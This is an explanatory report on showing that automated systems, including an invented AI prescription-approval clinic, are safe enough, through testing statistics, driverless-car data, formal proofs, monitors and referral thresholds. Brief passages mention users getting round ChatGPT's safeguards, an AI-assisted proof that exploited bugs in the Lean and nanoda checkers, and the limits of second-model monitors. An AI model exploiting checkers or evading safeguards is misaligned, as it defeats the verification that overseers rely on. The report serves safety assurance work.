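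According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who starts with no view about a system's reliability and sees it run for some time without failing should expect about an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. After 29,956 requests without a dangerous approval, such an observer would give the clinic about a 50% chance of getting through the next eight weeks without one.

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million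 miles. Showing that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

### Using what developers know before testing

RAND's calculation leaves out what developers know about a car before it reaches the road. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. An assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, then updates those probabilities as test results arrive. But few assessors can justify a probability for every rate, so they may fill the gaps with a convenient mathematical curve. When tests produce few failures or none, the conclusion can depend heavily on which curve they chose.

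In 2019, Zhao and colleagues therefore developed a form of conservative Bayesian inference that needs only a partial belief. In their example, a company aims for a car 100 times safer than human drivers and is 90% confident before road testing that it has succeeded. The researchers fill in the rest of the company's belief as pessimistically as that statement allows. If the company has succeeded, they assume the car only just meets the goal. If it has failed, they assume the car is very slightly worse than a human driver, because such a car would take the most miles to distinguish from an acceptable one.

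The odds in the company's favour therefore start at 9 to 1. For 95% confidence they must reach 19 to 1, so testing has to multiply them by 19/9, or about 2.1. Each mile without a death multiplies the odds by a tiny amount that depends on the difference between the human rate p and the goal g:

n ≈ ln(19/9) / (p − g)

With p at 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and g a hundredth of that, n is about 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If the company began with only 10% confidence, the odds would start at 1 to 9 and testing would have to multiply them by 171. That would take 476 million miles, well above RAND's figure. The two kinds of confidence mean different things, so these figures compare only how much evidence each requires.

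For the clinic, suppose the developers' goal is 1 dangerous approval in a million requests. If the clinic is 90% confident before testing that they have met this goal, it would need about 7,500 requests without a dangerous approval to support its limit of 1 in 10,000. If it is 10% confident, it would need about 52,000. At roughly 50%, it would need about as many as under the zero-failure rule, and at 95% it would not have to test at all.

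The developers therefore need good grounds for their prior confidence. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues suggested starting from the record of similar systems that engineers had verified in the same way, using the share that proved free of safety faults after long use. A simple shutdown mechanism might have such a record, but an AI system that approves prescriptions does not, so the clinic could hardly defend a figure of 90%. Testing also cannot support a claim stricter than the developers' original goal, however many requests the system then handles without failure, because the method does not include how confident the developers are in any lower failure rate.

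### Waymo's driverless miles

Self-driving cars have now covered distances on the scale that RAND calculated, mostly by carrying passengers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, 95% fewer than the 0.21 in its benchmark for human drivers. That is about 3 such crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Chance could have kept such a small count low, but the data would still be hard to reconcile with a reduction of less than about 85%.

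Waymo counts the crashes that federal rules require it to report, regardless of fault. The human benchmark uses police reports and mileage from the same areas, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human figure for crashes with any injury, because about a third of them go unreported to the police. It doesn't make this correction for serious injuries.

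Choosing the wrong unit could reverse such a comparison. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A company that counts only its own cars' miles must compare its crash rate with the second figure. Otherwise, a driverless car that crashed as often as a human driver would look twice as dangerous.

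The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate that RAND used, about 3 people would have died in 271.3 million miles of human driving. Even with no deaths over that distance, Waymo would have fallen just short of showing, with 95% confidence, that it was as safe as human drivers. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury figure but does not publish a separate comparison for them, because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result. The benchmark rate for serious injuries is about 20 times higher, so 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash would have been enough to beat it with 95% confidence.

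The 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of the software. Waymo argues that splitting them up would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown. But a poor new version could go unnoticed in the total. A new release that was no better than the human benchmark would be expected to cause only one serious-injury crash in its first 5 million miles. Waymo therefore assesses each release separately before deployment, with a safety case. The reporting rules also changed partway through the period, in June 2025, and Waymo (2025) published notes on how it had adapted its analysis.

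Because the company chose the methods, outside studies matter. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) analysed Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, through 2024, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. From the crash reports, they identified 64 crashes in which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. That rate was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers in the same areas, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but this was based on only 2 crashes.

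The IIHS researchers found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and Waymo's own figure is 82%. The agreement is reassuring because their benchmarks are so different. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS benchmark is 1.49, partly because Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and busy districts. The IIHS researchers also counted fewer Waymo crashes because they left out minor ones, and the two differences roughly cancelled out.

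Teoh and colleagues still relied on Waymo's mileage, and their judgments about the police were subjective. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, which reduces injuries even if the cars drive no better. Waymo replies that its cars also have 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflates, and that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard. Both benchmarks include drunk and distracted drivers, so beating these benchmarks does not show that the cars drive as well as a careful person.

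Nobody can apply the results to other companies either. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the others do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that driverless cars and people have, which doesn't require mileage. It includes every company that files reports, and its findings are consistent with Waymo's, but it cannot show whether driverless cars or people crash more often. Quartz reported in July 2026 that analysts also saw Waymo's use of pre-mapped city streets as a limitation.

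Waymo could collect most of this evidence only by putting cars on the road, so the evidence could not have justified the first driverless trip. The clinic, however, could test the AI system's approvals without exposing patients to them. It receives 29,956 requests in about eight weeks, and could run the system on them while pharmacists continued to make every decision. This would not show how carefully the pharmacists will check referred requests once the system handles the rest.

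### Ways to need fewer tests

Developers can reduce the number of tests by assuming more about how failures happen. Rare-event simulation makes dangerous situations more common than they really are, then adjusts the results to match their real frequency. Suppose that in real traffic another car makes a dangerous manoeuvre once in 100,000 miles. If the simulation includes it every 100 miles, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding cars to choose the moments when an aggressive move was most likely to cause a crash. This made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

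As with designed scenarios, the developers have to know how often each manoeuvre happens in reality. They also need a simulation that resembles real driving and includes every important kind of crash. If the simulated cars never tried the manoeuvre that causes most real crashes, the estimate would be far too low, and the developers couldn't tell from the results.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Feng, Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assessed an open-source driving system in simulation and on a test track. The system had 6 of the 14 driving skills tested, and crashed about 3 times in 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The assessment also found previously unknown dangerous scenarios. But a few thousand miles of ordinary simulation would be enough to measure such a high crash rate, so the result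 is little evidence that accelerated methods are accurate for cars as safe as human drivers.

The clinic can use the same idea without a simulator. Only a dangerous request can lead to a dangerous approval, so the clinic can leave safe requests out of the test. The managers allow the AI system to approve 8 (0.4%) of the 2,000 dangerous requests that arrive each year with the relevant facts. By the zero-failure rule, the clinic can show that the rate is below 0.4% by testing 748 dangerous requests, if the system refers them all. However, pharmacists would have to read about 75,000 randomly sampled requests to find 748 dangerous ones, so the clinic saves work only if it already has labelled examples or can write realistic ones. It would also need evidence about missing facts and pharmacists' mistakes, which account for the remaining 11 dangerous approvals in its allowance of 19.

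Extreme value theory is a way to estimate how often rare failures happen from records of near misses. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. In an invented example, a car has to brake 1,000 times per million miles at more than 4 m/s², 100 times at more than 5 m/s², and 10 times at more than 6 m/s². If the count kept falling tenfold with each extra 1 m/s², the car would need more than 9 m/s², about as much as its tyres can provide, once in 100 million miles. In practice, statisticians fit a curve to the most extreme values.

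This assumes that the pattern continues beyond the data and that crashes are near misses that went slightly further. A car that never detects a pedestrian doesn't brake at all, so its records would give no warning of that crash. The clinic would have trouble finding any measure of near misses. It might use the AI system's stated confidence, but the system would probably have been confident about the naproxen request, because nothing in the file looked wrong.

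Another substitute for counting crashes is counting how often a safety driver takes over from the car. Zhao and colleagues consider this measure potentially dangerous because it gives companies a reason to reduce takeovers instead of crashes. As the car improves, its safety driver may also come to trust it too much and fail to take over when necessary.

Redundancy reduces the number of tests needed the most. BMW made this kind of argument for automated driving in 2025. Suppose a car has two separate systems for detecting obstacles and hits something only if both fail. If each fails once in 1,000 times and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million times. A developer can support the figure for each system with 2,995 tests without a failure, whereas testing the pair directly would take about 3 million.

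The benefit of adding a second system depends almost entirely on the two failing independently. If 1% of each system's failures came from a cause that disabled both, such as thick fog, they would fail together about 11 times in a million. Butler and Finelli had already objected that experiments could not establish independence at very low failure rates, because testers would need to observe joint failures, and they were trying to avoid waiting for those. To show with 95% confidence that a second check catches at least 99% of the AI system's dangerous approvals, the clinic would have to test it on 299 of them and see it catch every one. If the AI system made 20 dangerous approvals a year, collecting 299 real ones would take about 15 years.

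## Checking each output automatically, and when a check amounts to proof

A second check can greatly reduce the testing that an AI system needs, but only if the system's owners have grounds to trust the check. Trust in the check is often easier to justify than trust in the system, because confirming an answer can take much less work than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 requires a search, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm that they are the factors. The multiplication is equally conclusive whether the factors came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or an AI system. A check that runs in operation also covers every case that arises, including those no tester thought of.

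Some answers are much harder to check than others. If the clinic's AI system refers a request because two medicines interact, it can name them, and a checker only has to look up that pair. Approvals are harder to check, and the errors the clinic most wants to catch are all approvals. An approval implies that nothing in the patient's record makes the medicine dangerous, and confirming that may mean reading the whole record, which is most of the original work.

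### From format rules to a second model

The weakest checks test only the form of an output. The clinic's software can require the answer to be exactly "approve" or "refer", the patient number to match the request, and the quantity to be no more than three months' supply. These rules are very easy to apply and catch malfunctions, such as a language model that replies with a paragraph of advice, but the naproxen approval would have passed them all.

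Domain rules use some medical knowledge to block unsafe requests, such as a dose above the daily maximum or a pair of medicines listed in a table of dangerous interactions. A rule like this works every time in the cases it covers, and engineers can test it thoroughly because it is ordinary software. It can't account for an interaction missing from the table or a medicine missing from the patient's list. Rules also stop safe requests. The process approves roughly 170,000 requests a year, so a rule that wrongly stopped 5% of them would send the pharmacists 8,500 more requests a year.

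A second model can read the notes and detect dangers that no rule covers, but no one can say in advance which errors it will catch. It is an independent check only if it does not share the causes of the AI system's errors, so a copy of the same model with the same file would be a poor choice, even if it were instructed to be suspicious.

Developers can also check the conditions in which an output was produced. In argument templates for a British defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe a monitor with separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. In the clinic, an environmental guard could refer any request outside the 60 permitted medicines, and a health guard could stop approvals when the feed of blood results fails. The dose and interaction rules would form the behaviour guard.

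### A proof that nobody had to read

The strongest check is possible when an output comes with a proof that a small, trusted program can verify. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step against the rules of logic. No one could have read it all, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

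They had to establish four things. The first was that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had published the statement more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have tailored it to the proof. It was also part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had vetted it. Second, dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Third, two separate tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines was exactly the one in Mathlib. Fourth, several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. These programs worked on an inert export, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered with them.

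A proof can also pass a check by assuming what it should prove. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, looked for extra assumptions and found that the main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. His 265-page guide to the argument was still unfinished two days after the release. It reduced the hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses in classical terms, but did not yet prove any of them outright. Mathematicians therefore knew the theorem was true without having to trust Claude, even though they could not yet explain why it was true.

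They did have to trust the checkers. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part of the program that accepts or rejects proofs. Lean's developers fixed the bug an hour after receiving a report of it, according to their account as quoted by skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug could have made the kernel accept any theorem at all, according to Lean's release notes (2026). A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit it and an unrelated bug in nanoda at the same time. In September, Lean's developers fixed three more bugs of this kind, which they had found by using AI to attack the kernel. Using two checkers protects much better against accidents than against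 a producer that searches for weaknesses in both.

This is why it mattered that so many checkers examined the Riemann proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound.

The statement being proved needs as much care as the checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would have made a proof impossible. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because the proof will go through and everyone will think it shows more than it does.

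In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader told only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so. Some statements are also long. A recent AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions.

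### Outputs whose safety can be stated exactly

Few automated processes have a goal as exact as a theorem, though software comes closest. Engineers can specify precisely that a program must never write outside its own memory, or never run two motors in opposite directions at once, and then prove that it meets the requirement for every possible input. The US defence research agency DARPA tested some verified components on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, and they withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers.

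The main obstacle to such proofs used to be the amount of work they took. One of those components, the operating system core seL4, has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof took 200,000 lines and 25 to 30 person-years. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes how quickly this is changing. His own subject, the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, took about 20 person-years to formalise. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. If AI can do the same for software, many more organisations could obtain proofs.

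The invented clinic might obtain a proof that some of its software never attaches one patient's file to another patient's request and never issues a prescription above the maximum dose in a stated table. It could not get a proof that the process makes no dangerous approvals, because the definition of a dangerous approval depends on what a pharmacist would refuse, and no one can write that down completely. It might get a proof of the narrower claim that no approved medicine has a listed interaction with anything on the patient's medicines list, but that claim would have been true of the naproxen approval.

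### Making the controller supply the evidence

A car's surroundings are harder to describe than a program's memory, but designers can still reduce how much they have to verify. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) propose requiring a car's main controller to justify each action to a much simpler monitor.

Engineers have long paired complex controllers with simple ones. The Boeing 777 has a secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within well-understood limits. In an automated car, however, perception is usually the most error-prone part. A monitor that relies on the car's perception repeats its mistakes, and one with its own equally good perception would be too complex to verify. For example, laser scanners pick up reflections from snowflakes, so a crude monitor that brakes for a few nearby reflections will stop the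 car on an empty road. If the monitor ignores a few reflections, the car may hit a motorcycle.

In Certified Control, the main controller handles the difficult task of filtering snow out of the laser readings. It then gives the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action and a selection of those readings. The scanner signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can select readings but cannot forge them. The monitor checks that every point is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance, that the points extend across the whole lane, and that the gaps between them are small enough.

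Each reading is physical evidence that the line from the scanner to a point is clear. Suppose the largest permitted gaps are 10 cm horizontally and 20 cm vertically. Any obstacle both wider and taller than this would block at least one of the lines, so if the certificate passes, the monitor can confirm that there is no such obstacle within the stopping distance without interpreting the scene. If the controller mistakes a real obstacle for snow and removes its points, it leaves a gap and the monitor rejects the certificate.

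Jackson and colleagues built the system on a one-tenth-scale car and dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow. The monitor accepted certificates when the way was clear. It rejected them when the researchers made the controller discard readings from plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries, even though that controller contained no machine learning. The researchers proved by hand that the monitor's code was correct.

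The proof assumes that the scanner and the brakes work. The monitor can miss a tall but very thin object that fits between the scanner's points, and it cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. A faulty controller can also fail to produce a good certificate when the road is clear, and the resulting stop could be dangerous on a motorway. The method does not suit a single network that turns camera images directly into steering, because such a network may not produce any evidence to check.

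The clinic could use the same design. With each approval, the AI system would have to supply a certificate listing every document in the patient's file, every current medicine, and the interaction-table entry for each pair of medicines. The records software would sign its own index of the file, and a short program would use the index to check that the certificate left nothing out. In the naproxen case, the index would include a scanned letter that the AI system had never received, so the request would go to a pharmacist. But if the system had received the letter and overlooked the word "apixaban", it would have listed the letter as read and the certificate would have passed. Unlike a laser reading, which shows that a line is clear, an entry in the certificate doesn't show that the AI system understood the document.

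### Proving properties of the network itself

Certified Control leaves the learned parts of the car unverified. Other researchers try to prove things about a neural network directly. They usually start with local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input x do not change the network's answer:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose components each differ from those of x by at most ε

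For an image classifier, x might be a photograph of a stop sign and ε a slight change in the brightness of each pixel. There are too many altered photographs to test one by one, so verification tools calculate the range of values each part of the network can take, working forward from the inputs to the output.

This example uses an invented network, small enough to work through by hand, with two inputs, a and b, and two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a − b). Its output is h₁ − h₂, and a positive output means "refer". When both inputs are 0.5, the output is 1. Will it stay positive if each input changes by up to 0.1?

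Both inputs now lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The difference a − b lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the unit replaces negative values with 0, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. The output is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which proves that the network will refer every one of these infinitely many inputs.

If the inputs can change by 0.3, the same method fails. It shows that h₁ is at least 0.4 and h₂ is at most 0.6, so the output is at least −0.2, which is too low to prove the property. The bound is loose because it combines the lowest h₁, which occurs when both inputs are 0.2, with the highest h₂, which occurs when a is 0.8. A tool can fix this by splitting the problem into cases. When a is at least b, the output simplifies to 2b, and otherwise it is a + b. Both are at least 0.4, so the property holds. But each unit that could be on either side of zero can double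 the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Much of the research is on finding tighter bounds so that tools need fewer splits.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2025 results of an annual contest in which researchers compare their tools. The contest's benchmarks have ranged from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Difficulty also depends on how much the input can change, so a tool may manage a large network when the changes are slight and fail on a smaller one when they are larger. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of weights. It's also unclear what ε would mean for clinical notes, where deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning.

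A network can be robust and still be wrong. If it misreads a stop sign, it may misread every slightly altered copy in the same way, and a tool would correctly prove it robust. Jackson and colleagues doubted that anyone knew which properties of a perception system were worth proving. A proof about a network also establishes little about the machine it controls. Sasaki et al. (2026) describe a companion contest on closed-loop behaviour, in which the network's output changes the state of a physical system and so affects the network's next input. Small overestimates in the bounds can then accumulate at every step. Four tools took part in 2026, on 12 problems.

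If the clinic trained a small classifier on blood results and ages, it could use these tools to show that a 2% measurement error would never turn a particular patient's referral into an approval. That would be useful, but it would not show whether the referral rules were right or whether the blood results belonged to the patient.

### Proof-based safety and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world. Developers would write a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then prove that the system meets the specification according to the model, or put an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

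Their case rests partly on the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Attackers may be better than testers at finding dangerous inputs, whereas a proof would cover every input its assumptions allow.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate is now below 0.4% a decade, which they credit to better theory. The comparison supports mathematical modelling, but bridge builders also leave wide safety margins for whatever their models omit, and they had many collapses to learn from.

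Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that the world is too messy for strong guarantees. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which developers could rarely provide. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that even with a proof, someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would prefer developers to spend their time working out what could go wrong.

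A model does not have to be accurate in every detail if it errs on the side of caution, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. For example, the formula for safe following distance assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, so the guarantee fails only if reality is worse than that. Developers can also monitor whether their assumptions hold during operation and switch the system to a safer mode if they do not. The University of York considers this monitoring essential for automated vehicles, but it helps only with assumptions that someone thought to monitor.

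In the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of proof-based safety replied that engineers need not verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. Another reader agreed that this could work for protecting a program against attack, but not for preventing the program from harming something else. To prove that a program would never trigger an unknown bug in somebody's database, its developers would have to describe every system on the internet that it might reach. The distinction seems sound, and it limits what a proof could show about AI agents. An agent's owner could prove that the agent never sends a message outside the company, but could hardly prove that none of its messages misleads anyone.

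Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to *Safeguarded AI*, a programme based on these ideas. In early 2024, ARIA set out to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that it cancelled plans for a team to develop specialised AI because general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway.

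In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current director, Ammann, writes that £18 million has moved from that work to software tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for physical systems. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and is due to finish at the end of 2027. One candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

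ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to doubts about modelling the world. Even so, the changes move the programme towards problems where the critics' objection is weakest, because a firewall deals mainly with other software, which engineers can describe exactly. Ammann expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and acknowledges that trust will then rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit.

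### Combining imperfect layers

The clinic has to rely on checks that catch only some errors, so it needs to measure how many they catch. Suppose it adds a second model that examines every approval and catches 90% of the dangerous ones. The AI system could then make a dangerous approval in 1 in 1,000 requests, because only 1 in 10,000 requests would lead to a dangerous approval that gets past the check. For simplicity, this calculation leaves out pharmacists' mistakes.

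If the AI system handled 2,995 requests without a dangerous approval, the zero-failure rule would give 95% confidence that its rate of dangerous approvals is below 1 in 1,000. To support the check's 90% catch rate, the clinic could give it 29 dangerous approvals and confirm that it catches them all. A check that caught exactly 90% would catch all 29 less than 5% of the time, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. Reviewing the 2,995 decisions would take the pharmacists about 250 hours, compared with 2,500 hours to test the whole process directly.

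The combined conclusion is weaker than either result alone. Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing an inadequate layer, so the chance that at least one does so could be as high as 10%. The clinic can claim at least 90% confidence that the process meets its target. To claim 95%, it could test each layer at 97.5% confidence, which would take 3,688 clean requests and 36 catches out of 36.

Most of the saving depends on where the 29 dangerous approvals come from. If the AI system makes one dangerous approval in every 1,000 requests, the clinic would have to examine about 29,000 requests to collect 29 natural errors, and more if the system makes them less often. Testing the whole process directly takes 29,956 requests, so almost nothing would be saved. A clinic that already had a few hundred labelled dangerous requests could run the AI system on them and use the ones it wrongly approved. Otherwise,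 the testers have to plant errors.

Planted errors might easily be simpler than real ones. Suppose the testers make all 29 by adding an anticoagulant to the medicines list of a patient who takes naproxen, and the check catches 90% of errors like these. If a fifth of the real errors arise because a letter never reached either model, the check will miss all of those and catch 90% of the rest, which is 72% of all real errors. It would then reduce the AI system's 200 dangerous approvals a year to 56, nearly three times the limit, although both tests had passed.

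Different developers can also make the same mistakes when they work from the same information. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote separately from one specification. In a million tests, the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Jackson and colleagues likewise warn that a second implementation adds less confidence than people often assume.

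AI models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Replacing the second model with a better one from another supplier may therefore add less protection than its accuracy suggests.

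The clinic can't use the 60% figure to estimate how often a second model would miss the first model's errors, because the figure counts only questions that both got wrong. To estimate that, the clinic needs results from its own cases, separated by cause of error. A check that uses different information may also be more useful than a second model. A simple program that searched the text of scanned letters for the names of anticoagulants could have stopped the naproxen prescription, even though it would contain much less medical knowledge than a second language model.

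## Referring doubtful cases to people and stopping safely

When an automatic check stops an approval, the clinic's process passes the request to a pharmacist. The AI system also refers requests it classifies as doubtful. Referral protects patients only if the right requests reach the pharmacists and the pharmacists decide them well. The AI system will sometimes have to stop altogether, so the process also needs a fallback, which is a safe action to take when it cannot continue normally.

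### Recognising a case the system should not decide

Many models give a confidence score with each answer. Developers may train the model to produce the score, calculate it from the strength of the output signal, or base it on whether the answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. A score is useful for referral if it ranks dangerous requests below safe ones. It is easier to interpret if it is also calibrated, which means, for example, that 99% of the requests rated 99% likely to be safe are safe.

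A score can have either property without the other. About 1% of the clinic's requests are dangerous, so a system that scored every request at 99% would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help in choosing which to refer. Conversely, *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that ranking errors well does not by itself establish the error rate among the accepted answers.

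Adelard advises engineers never to treat a confidence score as a probability or base reliability calculations on it. The score usually comes from the same model and inputs as the answer, so faults in the model or inputs affect the score too.

Another approach is to detect inputs unlike the training data. For the clinic, these might be records from a newly acquired practice with its own abbreviations. Adelard warns that all such detectors assume the training data match the inputs the system will receive in operation, and that some make the model less accurate. It recommends that developers not rely on them heavily and use the hazard analysis to work out what happens when a detector misses an unfamiliar input.

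The system also has to detect when it is leaving its operating context, often without being able to sense this directly. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that may drive itself only up to a certain intensity of rain. The car can't measure rain intensity, so it uses the point at which its automatic wipers switch to rapid. This is an acceptable proxy because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the limit. A drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h might use a limit of 12 km/h, since its readings are noisy and arrive late.

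The clinic needs a proxy for a recent hospital stay. It could refer a request to a pharmacist if a document was scanned into the patient's file in the last three months. This rule would have referred the naproxen request, but also many requests from patients whose only letter was about an eye test. It would miss a patient whose hospital letter had not yet arrived.

A system near a boundary may also switch rapidly between being inside and outside it. Hawkins and colleagues suggest treating the system as outside for a minimum period. If the clinic's feed of blood results kept dropping out, the software could wait until the connection had held for an hour before resuming approvals that depend on those results.

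### Setting the referral threshold

Once the clinic has a score, it must decide how high a score to require for approval. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that works with any score, even a badly calibrated one. The method uses a calibration set, which contains cases with known right answers that were not used in training.

For the clinic, let λ be the lowest score at which the AI system may approve a request. Each calibration request has a loss of 1 if the system would approve it at that threshold and it is dangerous, and a loss of 0 otherwise. Raising λ only turns approvals into referrals, so it can never increase a loss. The method chooses the lowest λ for which

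(nR(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of calibration requests, R(λ) is their average loss, B is the largest possible loss and α is the target. The extra B in the formula is the loss the next request would add if it went as badly as possible.

When each loss is 0 or 1, nR(λ) is the number of dangerous approvals, k, so the condition becomes (k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 1/10,000. Even if k is 0, n must be at least 9,999. With fewer calibration requests, no threshold qualifies and the method refers every request. One dangerous approval raises the minimum to 19,999.

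These invented results come from 50,000 calibration requests.

| Lowest score for approval | Dangerous approvals | (k + 1) / (n + 1), per 10,000 | Requests referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 31 | 6.4 | 6% |
| 0.95 | 12 | 2.6 | 10% |
| 0.98 | 4 | just under 1.0 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.4 | 27% |

The clinic would choose 0.98. The method then guarantees that the probability of a dangerous approval on the next request is at most 1 in 10,000, averaged over all the calibration sets the clinic might have drawn and all the requests that might come next. This bound may not hold for a particular patient or for the calibration set the clinic drew.

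Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that outlines growths in images of the gut, with a target of missing no more than 10% of each growth on average. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the model missed an average of 9.87%, which met the target. But the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so the model must have missed more than 10% in many of the divisions. For the clinic, if the score is finely graded, the true rate at the chosen threshold has about a 44% chance of being above the target and about a 3% chance of being more than double it. If the managers wanted 95% confidence that their own threshold met the target, they could allow only 1 dangerous approval in the 50,000, as under the testing rules, so they would have to choose a threshold of 0.99 and refer 27% of requests.

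*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) explains that a single threshold for everyone can meet the overall target even when most of the errors fall on difficult cases, and that more data will not fix this. Angelopoulos and colleagues would calculate a threshold for each group and use the strictest. For the clinic's patients on anticoagulants, who make 20,000 requests a year, this would require at least 9,999 calibration requests from that group alone, about half a year's worth.

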